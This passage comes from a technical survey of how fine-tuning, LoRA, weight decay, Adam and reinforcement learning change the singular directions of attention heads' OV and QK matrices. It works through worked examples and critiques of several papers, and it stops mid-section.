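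The same problem affects the search for new directions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) defines an intruder dimension as a high-ranking singular vector of a fine-tuned weight matrix whose cosine similarity to every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. A direction outside the original subspace would meet this definition, but so could an even mixture of 16 old directions, which has a cosine of 0.25 with each. To distinguish the two cases, we can project the vector onto the span of the old directions. The projection has length 1 for the mixture and less than 1 if the vector has any component outside that span. The definition also applies to individual weight matrices, and an intruder in $W_V$ may not be equally prominent in the OV matrix.

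### Small changes with large effects

The norm of a change, like a head's own singular values, can be a poor guide to its effect, because real inputs may hardly use the largest directions. Conangla Planes gives an extreme case in which an update's largest singular direction is perpendicular to every query in the task, so deleting that direction would change nothing.

The remedy is to weight the change by the inputs. Let $\bar{x}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j$ be the average vector that the head collects at position $i$. With the attention held fixed, the mean squared change in its output over a set of texts is

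$$\lVert \Delta W_{OV}\,\Sigma^{1/2} \rVert_F^2, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\,[\bar{x}_i \bar{x}_i^T] ,$$

and an SVD of $\Delta W_{OV}\,\Sigma^{1/2}$ ranks the pieces by how much they change the output on those texts.

For the QK matrix, the first step is to subtract each row's mean from the score changes, as with the scores themselves. Conangla Planes proves that if the remaining changes in a row form a vector of length $t$, the KL divergence between the old and new attention is at most the smaller of $t^2/4$ and $\sqrt{2}\,t$. If $t$ is 0.1, for example, the divergence is at most 0.0025. A large $t$ does not imply a large divergence. Raising a score from 20 to 25 when the only other score is 0 leaves the attention practically unchanged, but raising one of two tied scores by 2 moves its weight from 0.50 to 0.88. The bound covers only the attention weights, and later layers may amplify or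 cancel the difference.

### Which baseline to use

The subtraction should use the exact checkpoint that fine-tuning started from. If someone fine-tuned a chat model, subtracting the base model it was trained from would mix the effects of the chat training with those of the new data.

Interpreting the difference then requires comparing it with updates from other training runs that start from the same checkpoint. Random matrices and updates to unrelated models are too easy a comparison. Kawamoto and colleagues calculate how similar LoRA updates to two separately pre-trained models should be if each model's heads have independent, randomly oriented internal coordinates. For query and value updates spread evenly over 12 layers of 12 heads, the typical cosine similarity is at most about 0.0074. Two updates to the same model may be more similar because they start from the same weights and, if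 they share a task, the loss initially pushes both in the same direction. Kawamoto and colleagues prove that the average similarity between such runs is positive in a simplified model of early training, but the proof doesn't cover fully trained updates.

A cosine of 0.1 between two updates would therefore look large compared with 0.0074 but might be ordinary for any two fine-tunes of the same model. The best baseline is a set of control runs with the same starting checkpoint, LoRA placement, rank, learning rate and number of steps, but with unrelated training data. Repeating the original run with different random seeds shows which parts of the change are reproducible. A direction that appears in all the repeats and in none of the controls is a reasonable candidate for something the head learned from the data.

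## How the two matrices move during fine-tuning

Training changes a head in many small steps. At each step, gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (a measure of the model's prediction error), then adjusts the weights to lower it. These computed effects, called gradients, have a simple form for an attention head. They explain why the OV matrix can start to change before the QK matrix does, and why a head tends to keep to directions it already uses. However, most of the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while most fine-tuning uses the Adam optimiser, under which some of the results no longer hold.

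### The gradients

Let $o_i$ be the head's output at position $i$ and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Moving $o_i$ slightly in the direction $-g_i$ reduces the loss. For a head in the last layer, ignoring normalisation, $g_i = W_U^T(p_i - y_i)$, where $p_i$ contains the predicted probabilities and $y_i$ has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. For an earlier head, $g_i$ also includes the output's effects through later layers. The formulas below still apply, because a head's matrices affect the loss only through the head's output.

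With $\bar{x}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j$ for the average vector the head collects, the output is $o_i = W_{OV}\,\bar{x}_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{OV}} = \sum_i g_i\,\bar{x}_i^T .$$

Each position contributes a rank-one piece, which reads what the head attended to and writes along the error signal.

The QK gradient has to pass through the softmax. Raising the weight $A_{ij}$ adds more of $W_{OV}\,x_j$ to the output, so $\partial L/\partial A_{ij} = g_i^T W_{OV}\,x_j$. But raising one score $s_{ij}$ also takes attention away from the other tokens, by the rule $\partial A_{ik}/\partial s_{ij} = A_{ik}(\delta_{kj} - A_{ij})$, where $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 if $k = j$ and 0 otherwise. Combining the two gives

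$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \sum_k g_i^T W_{OV}\,x_k\; A_{ik}(\delta_{kj} - A_{ij}) = A_{ij}\; g_i^T\,(W_{OV}\,x_j - o_i) .$$

A token's score therefore rises if attending to that token alone would lower the loss more than the head's current mixture does. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive this formula for a single head. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) also derives it and compares it to reinforcement learning, where an action becomes more likely if it does better than average.

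Since $s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\,x_j$, leaving out $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, summing over all pairs of tokens gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{QK}} = \sum_i x_i\; g_i^T\,W_{OV}\,C_i ,$$

where $C_i$ is the attention-weighted covariance of the candidates from the previous section. The OV matrix appears in the QK gradient, but the QK matrix affects the OV gradient only through the attention weights.

### When a head can learn where to look

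In the three-coordinate head from the first section, the second token gives the first token a weight of 0.73 and itself 0.27, and the head writes 1.46 into the second coordinate. Suppose $g_2 = [0,-1,0]^T$, so the loss would fall if that coordinate rose. If the second token attended only to the first, the head would write 2, so the first token's score has a gradient of $-0.73 \times (2 - 1.46) \approx -0.39$. The second token's score has a gradient of +0.39, so gradient descent raises the first score and lowers the second.

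If the loss would instead fall when the third coordinate rose, both score gradients would be zero, because the head writes nothing to that coordinate whichever token it attends to. A head can learn where to attend only if the outputs it would write from different tokens already affect the loss differently.

A head that gives nearly all its attention to one token also has almost no QK gradient. If the third coordinate of the second token were 10 instead of 1, the first token's weight would be 0.99995 and the gradient would shrink from −0.39 to −0.00009. The OV gradient doesn't shrink like this, so fine-tuning with plain gradient descent can change what such a head writes far more easily than where it attends.

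A head's attention can also stop changing while it is still spread over several tokens, once attending more to any of them would reduce the loss equally. Agarwal and colleagues use this to explain why attention patterns in their small models seemed to settle while the values kept changing and the predictions kept improving. They also trained a one-head model to predict sequences of eight symbols. A learning rate ten times higher for the values lowered the final loss from 2.058 to 1.970, but this is weak support for their account because the model may simply have needed larger steps. With equal learning rates, its predictions were still almost uniform after 1,000 steps, with an entropy of 2.077, compared with 2.079 for guessing evenly.

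### Training the factors instead of the product

Training adjusts $W_O$ and $W_V$, not their product. If $G$ is the OV gradient above, the factors have gradients

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_O} = G\,W_V^T, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_V} = W_O^T\,G ,$$

and one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the OV matrix by approximately

$$\Delta W_{OV} \approx -\eta\,\big(W_O W_O^T\,G + G\,W_V^T W_V\big) .$$

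The first term writes only to directions that $W_O$ already writes to, and the second reads only from directions that $W_V$ already reads from. Neither term therefore includes any part of $G$ that would read a new feature and write it in a new direction. That part can enter only through the product of the two factor changes, which is of order $\eta^2$ in a single step, or gradually over many steps.

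The three-coordinate head shows this too. Suppose the loss would fall if the third coordinate rose, so $g_2 = [0,0,-1]^T$ and $\bar{x}_2 = [0.73,\,0,\,0.27]^T$. Training the OV matrix directly would add $\eta\,[0.73,\,0,\,0.27]$ to its third row. Training the factors adds only $\eta\,[0.73,\,0,\,0]$, because $W_V$ doesn't read the third coordinate. $W_V$ doesn't change in this step, because $W_O$ doesn't yet write to the third coordinate. With $\eta = 0.1$, $W_O$ becomes $[0,\,2,\,0.073]^T$. At the next step the head writes slightly more into the third coordinate when it attends to the first token, so that token's score now has a gradient of about −0.014, and the queries and keys start to change one step after the output matrix.

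The factors also affect how fast each direction changes. If they are balanced, meaning that $W_O^T W_O = W_V W_V^T$, gradient descent multiplies the part of $G$ that reads $v_l$ and writes $u_k$ by $\sigma_k + \sigma_l$, so the head changes fastest along the directions it already uses most strongly. Without balance, two heads with the same OV matrix can change at different speeds. For example, if the factors are single numbers, 2 and 6 have the same product as 4 and 3, but the step in the product is $-40\eta G$ for the first pair and $-25\eta G$ for the second.

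The QK matrix follows the same rule. If $H$ is its gradient, then

$$\Delta W_{QK} \approx -\eta\,\big(W_Q^T W_Q\,H + H\,W_K^T W_K\big) .$$

LoRA further restricts how the OV matrix can change. When an adapter $BA$ is added to the value matrix and $B$ starts at zero, the first step changes only $B$. The OV matrix then changes by $-\eta\,W_O W_O^T\,G\,A^T A$, where $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the OV matrix. The new read directions are therefore combinations of the random rows of $A$, and the head can learn better ones only as $A$ changes.

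### A head that learns to infer the question

In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) follow these dynamics through an entire fine-tuning task. For example, a model should complete the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," with "Greece". It has to infer from the examples that the answer should be a country, then recall the right one.

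They first trained a two-layer model on artificial data with 256 subjects and eight types of attribute, such as country or year built. Each pretraining sequence described one subject, and the filler words before an attribute indicated its type. The model learned the facts but almost never answered prompts made only of examples. They then fine-tuned it on such prompts using half of the subjects, and it could answer prompts about the other half too. Fine-tuning also worked when its sequences kept one to five filler words before each attribute, even though the test prompts had none.

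To explain this, Vasudeva and colleagues analysed a one-layer attention-only model. A single relation token names the attribute's type, and a separator comes before each attribute. The embeddings are one-hot, so each token and position has its own coordinate. Two heads, the relation head and the subject head, predict the attribute at the separator. A third head handles the other positions.

In the table below, $e$ is the separator's vector, $r_\ell$ is the relation token for type $\ell$, and $s_j$ is subject $j$. The vector $t_\ell$ is the sum of all attributes of type $\ell$, and $n_j$ is the sum of all attributes that don't belong to subject $j$. The vector $p$ marks recent positions, $p_{-1}$ marks the position just before the last token, and $\beta$ is a large number that makes attention sharp. Vasudeva and colleagues write each QK matrix as the transpose of the one in the table.

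| Matrix | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Relation head, QK | $\beta\,e\,(\sum_\ell r_\ell + p)^T$ | $\beta\,e\,(\sum_\ell r_\ell + \sum_\ell t_\ell)^T$ |
| Relation head, OV | $\sum_\ell t_\ell\,r_\ell^T$ | $\sum_\ell t_\ell\,r_\ell^T + \sum_\ell t_\ell\,t_\ell^T$ |
| Subject head, QK | $\beta\,e\,(\sum_j s_j)^T$ | $\beta\,e\,(\sum_j s_j + p_{-1})^T$ |
| Subject head, OV | $-\sum_j n_j\,s_j^T$ | $-\sum_j n_j\,s_j^T$ |

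After pretraining, the relation head attends to the latest relation token and adds 1 to the logit of every attribute of that type. The subject head attends to the subject and subtracts 1 from every attribute that isn't the subject's. For a prompt about the Parthenon's country, "Greece" gets 1, "Italy" gets 1 − 1 = 0, the year the Parthenon was built gets 0, and the year the Colosseum was built gets −1.

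The example prompts contain no relation tokens, so the relation head spreads its attention evenly and writes nothing. The subject head splits its attention evenly among all the subjects in the prompt, although only the last one matters. Fine-tuning corrects both problems in two steps.

In the first step, the subject head's score for the last subject rises because the other subjects' outputs usually suppress the correct answer and the last subject's output does not. Averaged over many prompts, this adds a preference for the position just before the final separator. The size of this preference is proportional to $\frac{1}{m}\big(1 - \frac{1}{U}\big)$, where $m$ is the number of subjects in the prompt, $U$ is the number of possible values of the attribute, and $1/U$ is the chance that another subject shares the answer.

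The relation head attends equally to every token in the prompt, and the error signal points towards the correct answer. The attributes in the prompt always have the same type as the answer, so the OV gradient links each attribute to all the attributes of its type, which adds the new term $\sum_\ell t_\ell\,t_\ell^T$. The relation head's QK gradient is exactly zero because, at this point, the head's output would be zero whichever prompt token it attended to.

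At the second step, attending to an attribute now raises the correct answer's score, so the relation head's QK matrix receives its first gradient. Attributes make up about a third of the prompt, so the effect of attending to one is about two-thirds above the head's average, while the effect of attending to a subject is about a third below it. Both fractions appear in the updated QK matrix, which favours attributes and disfavours subjects.

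Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, if $\beta$ is large enough, the model after these steps answers correctly for every subject, including those absent from fine-tuning. They start from the exact matrices in the pretraining column, leave out the third head, and average the gradient over all possible prompts. They assume many subjects, short prompts, and fine-tuning data that include every attribute value. They also remove the part of the relation head's OV update that reads the separator. Because they assume the subject head's OV matrix stays fixed, the theorem doesn't explain why training would leave it unchanged.

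To check the theory, they trained a one-layer, three-head model with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. The attention patterns matched the predicted ones before and after fine-tuning, and the heads' outputs closely matched the predictions. The subject head's OV matrix barely changed, while the relation head's gained the links between attributes. These are good checks of the start and end points, but the weights are plotted only at the end of pretraining and the end of fine-tuning, so the plots don't show whether the OV matrix moved first. The trained model also doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because its prompts are 17 tokens long and the theorem allows at most 12 with these settings.

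The solution isn't unique, since a model trained with another random seed may learn a subject head that promotes the subject's own attributes instead of suppressing the others. When Vasudeva and colleagues pretrained on 2,048 subjects, the model recalled the facts perfectly, but its heads matched the predicted outputs poorly and it generalised less well after fine-tuning.

One-hot embeddings and a single layer also make the problem much easier than it would be in a language model. Real token vectors overlap, so a link learned for one attribute would partly apply to similar tokens. The theorem assumes that training updates the OV and QK matrices directly, which avoids the filtering that comes from training their factors.

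In the table, the change in the relation head's OV matrix has new read directions but writes only along the old directions $t_\ell$. LoRA on the values could produce this change with a rank of eight, one for each type. The theorem's actual update also has a term that links each fine-tuning subject to its own attributes. This term ends up having no effect because the head stops attending to subjects, but under the formula, with the experiment's settings, it accounts for about a quarter of the new terms' combined squared size. Someone who looked only at the weight change could easily conclude that the relation head had learned facts about individual subjects.

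### When each matrix depends on the other

The OV matrix could move first in that example because even an unfocused average of the prompt contained useful information about the answer's type. In other tasks, that average is useless. He, Pan and colleagues (*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, 2025) trained one-layer softmax attention from random weights on prompts made of pairs $(x, y)$, where $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. The vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new input $x_q$.

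In the trained heads, the QK matrix was close to a multiple $\kappa$ of the identity on the coordinates that hold $x$. The OV matrix affected the prediction through a single number, $\omega$, which multiplied the $y$ values. When $\kappa$ is small, expanding the softmax shows that a head predicts roughly

$$\omega\,\bar{y} + \omega\,\kappa\,(w \cdot x_q) ,$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the $y$ values in the prompt. The first term doesn't help, because the new input is independent of the old ones. Only the second term is useful, and it depends on the product $\omega\kappa$. If both are zero, the average gradient is zero for each, so neither starts to change. If only one is zero, the other gives it a gradient, and after that each can help the other grow.

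This also explains the pattern He and colleagues found. Within each head, $\omega$ and $\kappa$ had the same sign. A positive head attends to inputs similar to $x_q$ and adds their $y$ values, while a negative head attends to opposite inputs and subtracts theirs. Across heads, the $\kappa$ values had nearly the same magnitude and the $\omega$ values summed to about zero, so the useless $\bar{y}$ terms cancelled and the useful terms added together. The pattern appeared early in training, and models with at least two heads made smaller errors than models with one head. The models were trained from scratch, so the results show how the two matrices can depend on each other but not what happens when fine-tuning starts from a working head.

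### Weight decay and low rank

The gradients keep a head close to its old directions, but they don't by themselves make its matrices low-rank beyond the limit set by $d_{head}$. Weight decay can. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which in plain gradient descent is the same as adding the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\lVert W_O \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_V \rVert_F^2\big)$$

to the loss. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, study what this does to the product. The penalty is never smaller than $\lambda \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*$, where the nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values, and the two are equal when the factors are balanced. For example, the factors 2 and 6 have a penalty of $20\lambda$. Factors of $\sqrt{12}$ and $\sqrt{12}$ give the same product but a penalty of only $12\lambda$, which is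 $\lambda$ times the product.

Weight decay also creates this balance. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, the loss gradients cancel out of the difference $D = W_O^T W_O - W_V W_V^T$, leaving

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -2\lambda D .$$

The difference therefore shrinks exponentially, and weight decay on the factors becomes a nuclear-norm penalty on the OV matrix. The same argument applies to the queries and keys. Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that the loss with weight decay and the loss with the nuclear-norm penalty have matching local minima, provided the matrices are limited to the rank the head allows.

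A nuclear-norm penalty pushes every singular value toward zero with equal force, however small the value, so it can reduce weak ones to zero. In a simple linear model, Kobayashi and colleagues show that a target strength $s$ becomes $s - \lambda$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.8, 0.3 and 0. If the model used a single matrix instead of two factors, the same strengths would become about 0.83, 0.42 and 0.08, and the rank would stay at three.

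In language models with 125 million parameters, Kobayashi and colleagues found that stronger weight decay on the attention layers greatly reduced the effective rank of both products. With the MLPs' decay held at 0.1, perplexity fell slightly from 11.72 with no decay on attention to 11.67 at 0.1, then rose to 11.70 at 0.25. They also found that the factors in Llama 2 7B are close to balanced, as their theory predicts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random factors of equal scale are already roughly balanced in a narrow head, and gradient flow preserves that balance even without weight decay. Balance also doesn't show how much the decay lowered the rank. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that in OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, more decay lowers the rank of both products, but the default setting of 0.1 leaves them near full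 rank.

Weight decay has little effect in a short fine-tuning run. AdamW multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a decay of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, this shrinks $W_V$ and $W_O$ by only 0.1% each, and their product, the OV matrix, by about 0.2%. In full fine-tuning, decay also pulls the whole matrix towards zero rather than lowering the rank of the change. With LoRA, decay on $B$ and $A$ does penalise the nuclear norm of the change, but even at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ it would shrink them by only about 2% over the same run. A low-rank change after brief fine-tuning therefore probably has another cause.

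### Rank that grows in stages

Another possible cause is that training learns one direction at a time. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, prove this for attention heads whose four matrices are all diagonal. Each entry of a product is then two numbers multiplied together, $u$ and $v$, which follow

$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,g, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,g ,$$

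where $g$ is the downhill direction for that entry. Each number's speed is proportional to the other, so if both start very small, they grow exponentially at a rate set by $g$. Suppose two entries start at the same size and grow at rates of 1 and 0.5. By the time the first has grown a thousandfold, the second has grown only about 32-fold. The first entry becomes large while the rest are still negligible, the loss drops and then levels off, and eventually another entry takes off. At each stage, the rank of one head's OV or QK matrix rises by at most one.

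The theorem applies only to gradient flow from small starting weights, and it doesn't cover losses that keep pushing the weights towards infinity. But Boix-Adserà and colleagues saw similar behaviour in ordinary vision transformers and GPT-2 trained with Adam. They measured the difference between each product and its random starting value. The effective rank of this difference rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the starting matrix. In vision transformers, smaller starting weights made the effect stronger.

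Fine-tuning starts from large, trained weights rather than the random weights those models started from. LoRA looks more like the theorem's setting because its product $BA$ starts at zero, but only $B$ is zero, while $A$ is random and not especially small. $B$ therefore starts growing immediately, without the long plateau that occurs when both factors are tiny. Boix-Adserà and colleagues leave the connection to LoRA as an open question.

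### What changes under Adam

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. A weight with small but steady gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients. The limits on what a change to one factor alone can read or write hold for any optimiser.

The results about speed are less certain because Adam largely removes the advantage of strong singular directions and doesn't preserve the balance between factors. Kobayashi and colleagues note that exponential convergence is no longer guaranteed under AdamW, although in a small model the factors still became balanced, and did so faster with stronger weight decay. In the contextual-recall example, the relation head's first QK gradient is exactly zero, so Adam wouldn't move that matrix first either. In a real model, the gradient would probably be small but not zero, and Adam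 could turn it into a full-sized step. The OV and QK matrices might then start to change at almost the same time.

Adam can also turn a low-rank gradient into a high-rank update. Its first step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every weight moves by the same amount. For example, a square matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $i - j + \tfrac12$ has rank two at any size above one, but the matrix of its signs has full rank. The theory for gradient flow therefore can't guarantee the low-rank changes that Boix-Adserà and colleagues measured with Adam.

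If a saturated head's gradient is tiny but steady, Adam can still move its queries and keys at nearly the normal speed, so its QK matrix may change a lot. The head's behaviour may hardly change, because saturated attention barely responds to changes in its scores. A large change in the QK matrix of such a head therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning changed which tokens it attends to.

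## How far fine-tuning moves the weights, and in which directions

Most studies find that fine-tuning leaves most of a weight matrix's singular values and singular vectors nearly unchanged. Results differ for the singular vectors with the largest singular values, which seem to stay in place in some studies and change almost completely in others. This is partly because researchers match old vectors to new ones in different ways, and partly because full fine-tuning, LoRA and reinforcement learning change the weights differently. Most studies decompose matrices that cover all the heads in a layer, so their results may not hold for the OV and QK matrices of a single head.

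### OV matrices before and after

Gentile and colleagues, whose SITH method labels write directions with phrases, compared the OV matrices themselves. In separate runs, they trained CLIP's image network to recognise flowers, pet breeds or bird species, using full fine-tuning and then LoRA of rank 8. They trained only the value and output matrices of the last four layers. Each layer has 16 heads, so each run gives 64 pairs of OV matrices.

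To measure how far the write directions moved, they matched each old direction $u_k$ with the most similar new direction, $u'_{m(k)}$, using each direction once. They then computed

$$\mathrm{Sim} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k \big(|u_k \cdot u'_{m(k)}|\;\sigma_k\,\sigma'_{m(k)}\big)^2}{\sum_k (\sigma_k\,\sigma'_k)^2}} ,$$

which is 1 if every write direction stayed where it was. By this measure, the write directions barely moved on any of the three datasets, with either training method.

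Gentile and colleagues took the SVD of the change in the OV matrix, $\Delta W_{OV}$, and labelled each of its write directions with five phrases. GPT-5-mini rated the phrases as relevant to the training task for most directions. After training on flowers, the strongest directions had phrases such as "alpine flowers" and "oriental photinia". After training on pets, they had "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau", and after training on birds, "black catbird" and "chiffchaff".

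They conclude that fine-tuning mainly reweights directions a head already has. The results fit this, but they would also fit fine-tuning adding a few weak new directions, because the similarity measure depends heavily on strength. Suppose a head has two write directions with strengths of 10 and 1, and fine-tuning turns the weaker one to a completely new direction. The similarity is still 0.99995. The measure also ignores read directions and signs, so it would not detect a head that started to read something else or reversed its effect.

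Some of the stability in the LoRA runs comes from the method, because a rank-8 change to a head's output matrix leaves at least 56 of its 64 write dimensions available, whatever the data. The stability under full fine-tuning is more informative because that training could have replaced all 64. The subspace overlap described earlier would test reweighting directly.

The language-model judge is another weakness. A fair control would ask it the same question about a head's original directions, or about a change from training on something else. If it also called many of those relevant to flowers, a majority of yes answers would mean little. The experiment gives no evidence about QK matrices because the queries and keys stayed frozen. Gentile and colleagues leave the analysis of QK matrices to future work.

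### Whole layers and single heads

A layer's value matrix stacks the value matrices of its heads. The read directions of any matrix $M$ are the eigenvectors of $M^T M$, and its singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues. For the whole layer,

$$W_V^T W_V = \sum_h (W_V^h)^T\, W_V^h ,$$

so the SVD of a layer's value matrix describes what its heads read in total. Suppose one head reads direction $a$, another reads direction $b$ with the same strength, and training makes them swap. The sum stays the same, and so do the layer's singular values and read directions. But both heads' OV matrices have changed.

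A whole-layer SVD can miss a change in what a head does, and it can also show a change that has no effect. For example, doubling one head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves the head's OV matrix exactly the same, but generally changes the singular values of the layer's full value and output matrices.

### Did the strongest directions move?

Si, Yang and colleagues (*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a large set of commonsense questions. In randomly selected layers, they compared the query, key, value and two MLP matrices before and after fine-tuning. In each kind of matrix, the largest singular values grew while the rest hardly changed. The singular vectors with the largest values ended up nearly perpendicular to their old counterparts, while those with smaller values stayed close to theirs. Si and colleagues infer that fine-tuning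 puts new knowledge into a few new directions.

Their comparison matches vectors by rank, so the strongest new vector goes with the strongest old one, the next with the next, and so on. A change in order can then look like a change in direction. For example,

$$\begin{bmatrix}10&0\\0&9\end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix}10&0\\0&11\end{bmatrix}$$

only strengthens an existing direction. But the largest singular value rises from 10 to 11, the next rises from 9 to 10, and both rank-matched cosines are zero. This reproduces the main pattern that Si and colleagues found, without any new direction.

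*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, by Shuttleworth and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing each new singular vector with every old one. The paper studies RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier, and LLaMA2-7B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on code or mathematics. In fully fine-tuned models, almost every one of the ten strongest singular vectors in a matrix had a close match among the old ones, with required cosines between 0.6 and 0.9. Reordering could explain why this seems to contradict the result for Llama 3 8B, but so could differences in the models, data or learning rates. Computing best-match cosines for Si and colleagues' models would help to show whether reordering is the cause.

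### Intruder dimensions

Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA often produced intruder dimensions in Shuttleworth and colleagues' comparison. These are the strong but poorly matched singular vectors defined earlier. They appeared in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256 and in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. At a rank of 2,048, LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics had none and looked much like the fully fine-tuned model. Intruder dimensions grew gradually during training, changing direction as they became stronger. Models of every rank had them when LoRA's scaling constant $\alpha$ was fixed at 8, but there were fewer when $\alpha$ was set to twice the rank.

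The original LoRA paper, published by Hu and colleagues in 2021, compared the query matrix $W_Q$ from GPT-3's 48th layer with a rank-4 LoRA update to it. If $U$ and $V$ contain the update's output and input singular vectors, the norm of $U^T W_Q V$ measures how strongly the original matrix already acts along those directions. This norm was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own four strongest directions. The update's norm was 6.91, about 21.5 times 0.32. Hu and colleagues concluded that LoRA amplifies directions that the original matrix contains but doesn't emphasise. For a rank-64 update, the same ratio was only about 1.9.

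The same change can amplify old directions and add an intruder, because an intruder can be a mixture of old directions. If LoRA strengthens a mixture of many weak singular vectors enough, the mixture becomes one of the strongest singular vectors in the new matrix. In a square matrix of full rank, every intruder is a mixture of the old singular vectors, since they span the whole space. The 2021 measurement covers one matrix in one model and combines all of the layer's heads, so it is better evidence that such changes occur than that they are typical.

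Shuttleworth and colleagues also linked intruders to forgetting, which they measured as worse performance on the original training text or on unrelated tasks. The number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.971 across RoBERTa checkpoints trained on one task, and 0.59 in LLaMA2-7B. Neither model showed a significant relation between intruders and accuracy on the new task.

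To test for a causal link, they rescaled the strongest intruder in each weight matrix:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T ,$$

where $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing and $\lambda = 0$ removes it. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, $\lambda = 0.3$ reduced forgetting by 33.3% and test accuracy by only 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model, $\lambda = 0.7$ reduced forgetting by 33.2% without affecting accuracy. Weakening an old singular vector of similar strength made forgetting worse, which is a good control because it shows that shrinking just any strong direction doesn't help.

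The evidence that intruders contribute to LoRA's forgetting is therefore fairly strong, but intruders can't explain forgetting in general. Fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders, yet they usually forgot more than LoRA models when trained on a single task. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, however, each task added its own intruders to the LoRA model, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than under full fine-tuning.

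### Reinforcement learning changes fewer stored weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers it is given. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model usually writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics or code, the reward often comes from an automatic check of the answer.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. Its RL category includes some methods that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). The weights unchanged after RL were spread fairly evenly over the layers and over the query, key,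 value, output and MLP matrices, so the changes weren't concentrated in attention.

They counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than $10^{-5}$. A weight of 0.0001 could therefore change by 10% and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance that scales with the weight, which amounts to checking whether the stored 16-bit value changed at all. The gap remained:

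| Starting model | Further training | Unchanged weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6 |
| The resulting model | RL | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL, mathematics | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL, mixed tasks (two models) | 36.3 and 38.4 |

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights have a nonzero gradient at each step of RL, yet about 99% keep the same value in bfloat16. A weight $w$ has to move by roughly $|w|/256$ before its stored value changes, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At the paper's learning rate of 0.000003, a typical Adam step is about that same 0.000003, so this weight may need some 26 steps in the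 same direction before its stored value changes.

Standard training also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small steps add up. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that updates to such a copy can change every weight, whereas training directly in bfloat16 needs a higher learning rate to make up for the steps lost to rounding. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that more weights change as RL continues, as expected if small steps accumulate.

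The difference between RL and supervised fine-tuning is therefore partly due to learning rates. RL tends to use lower ones because large steps make it unstable. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, this happened above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Both papers also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity largely disappears when the weights are in 32-bit precision.

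Mukherjee and colleagues had proposed another explanation, that RL changes few weights because its training data are close to what the model already produces. They repeated training while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models matched or beat the originals on the tests, and between 90.5% and 94.0% of their weights were equal to the originals'. This shows that changing the frozen weights was unnecessary, but not that those weights had no gradient.

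### Do RL updates avoid the strongest directions?

Zhu and colleagues also compared singular values and vectors. They measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by the $k$ strongest singular vectors before and after training, so a change of order within that group doesn't matter. For singular values, they used the relative shift

$$\frac{\lVert \sigma(W') - \sigma(W_0) \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma(W_0) \rVert_2} ,$$

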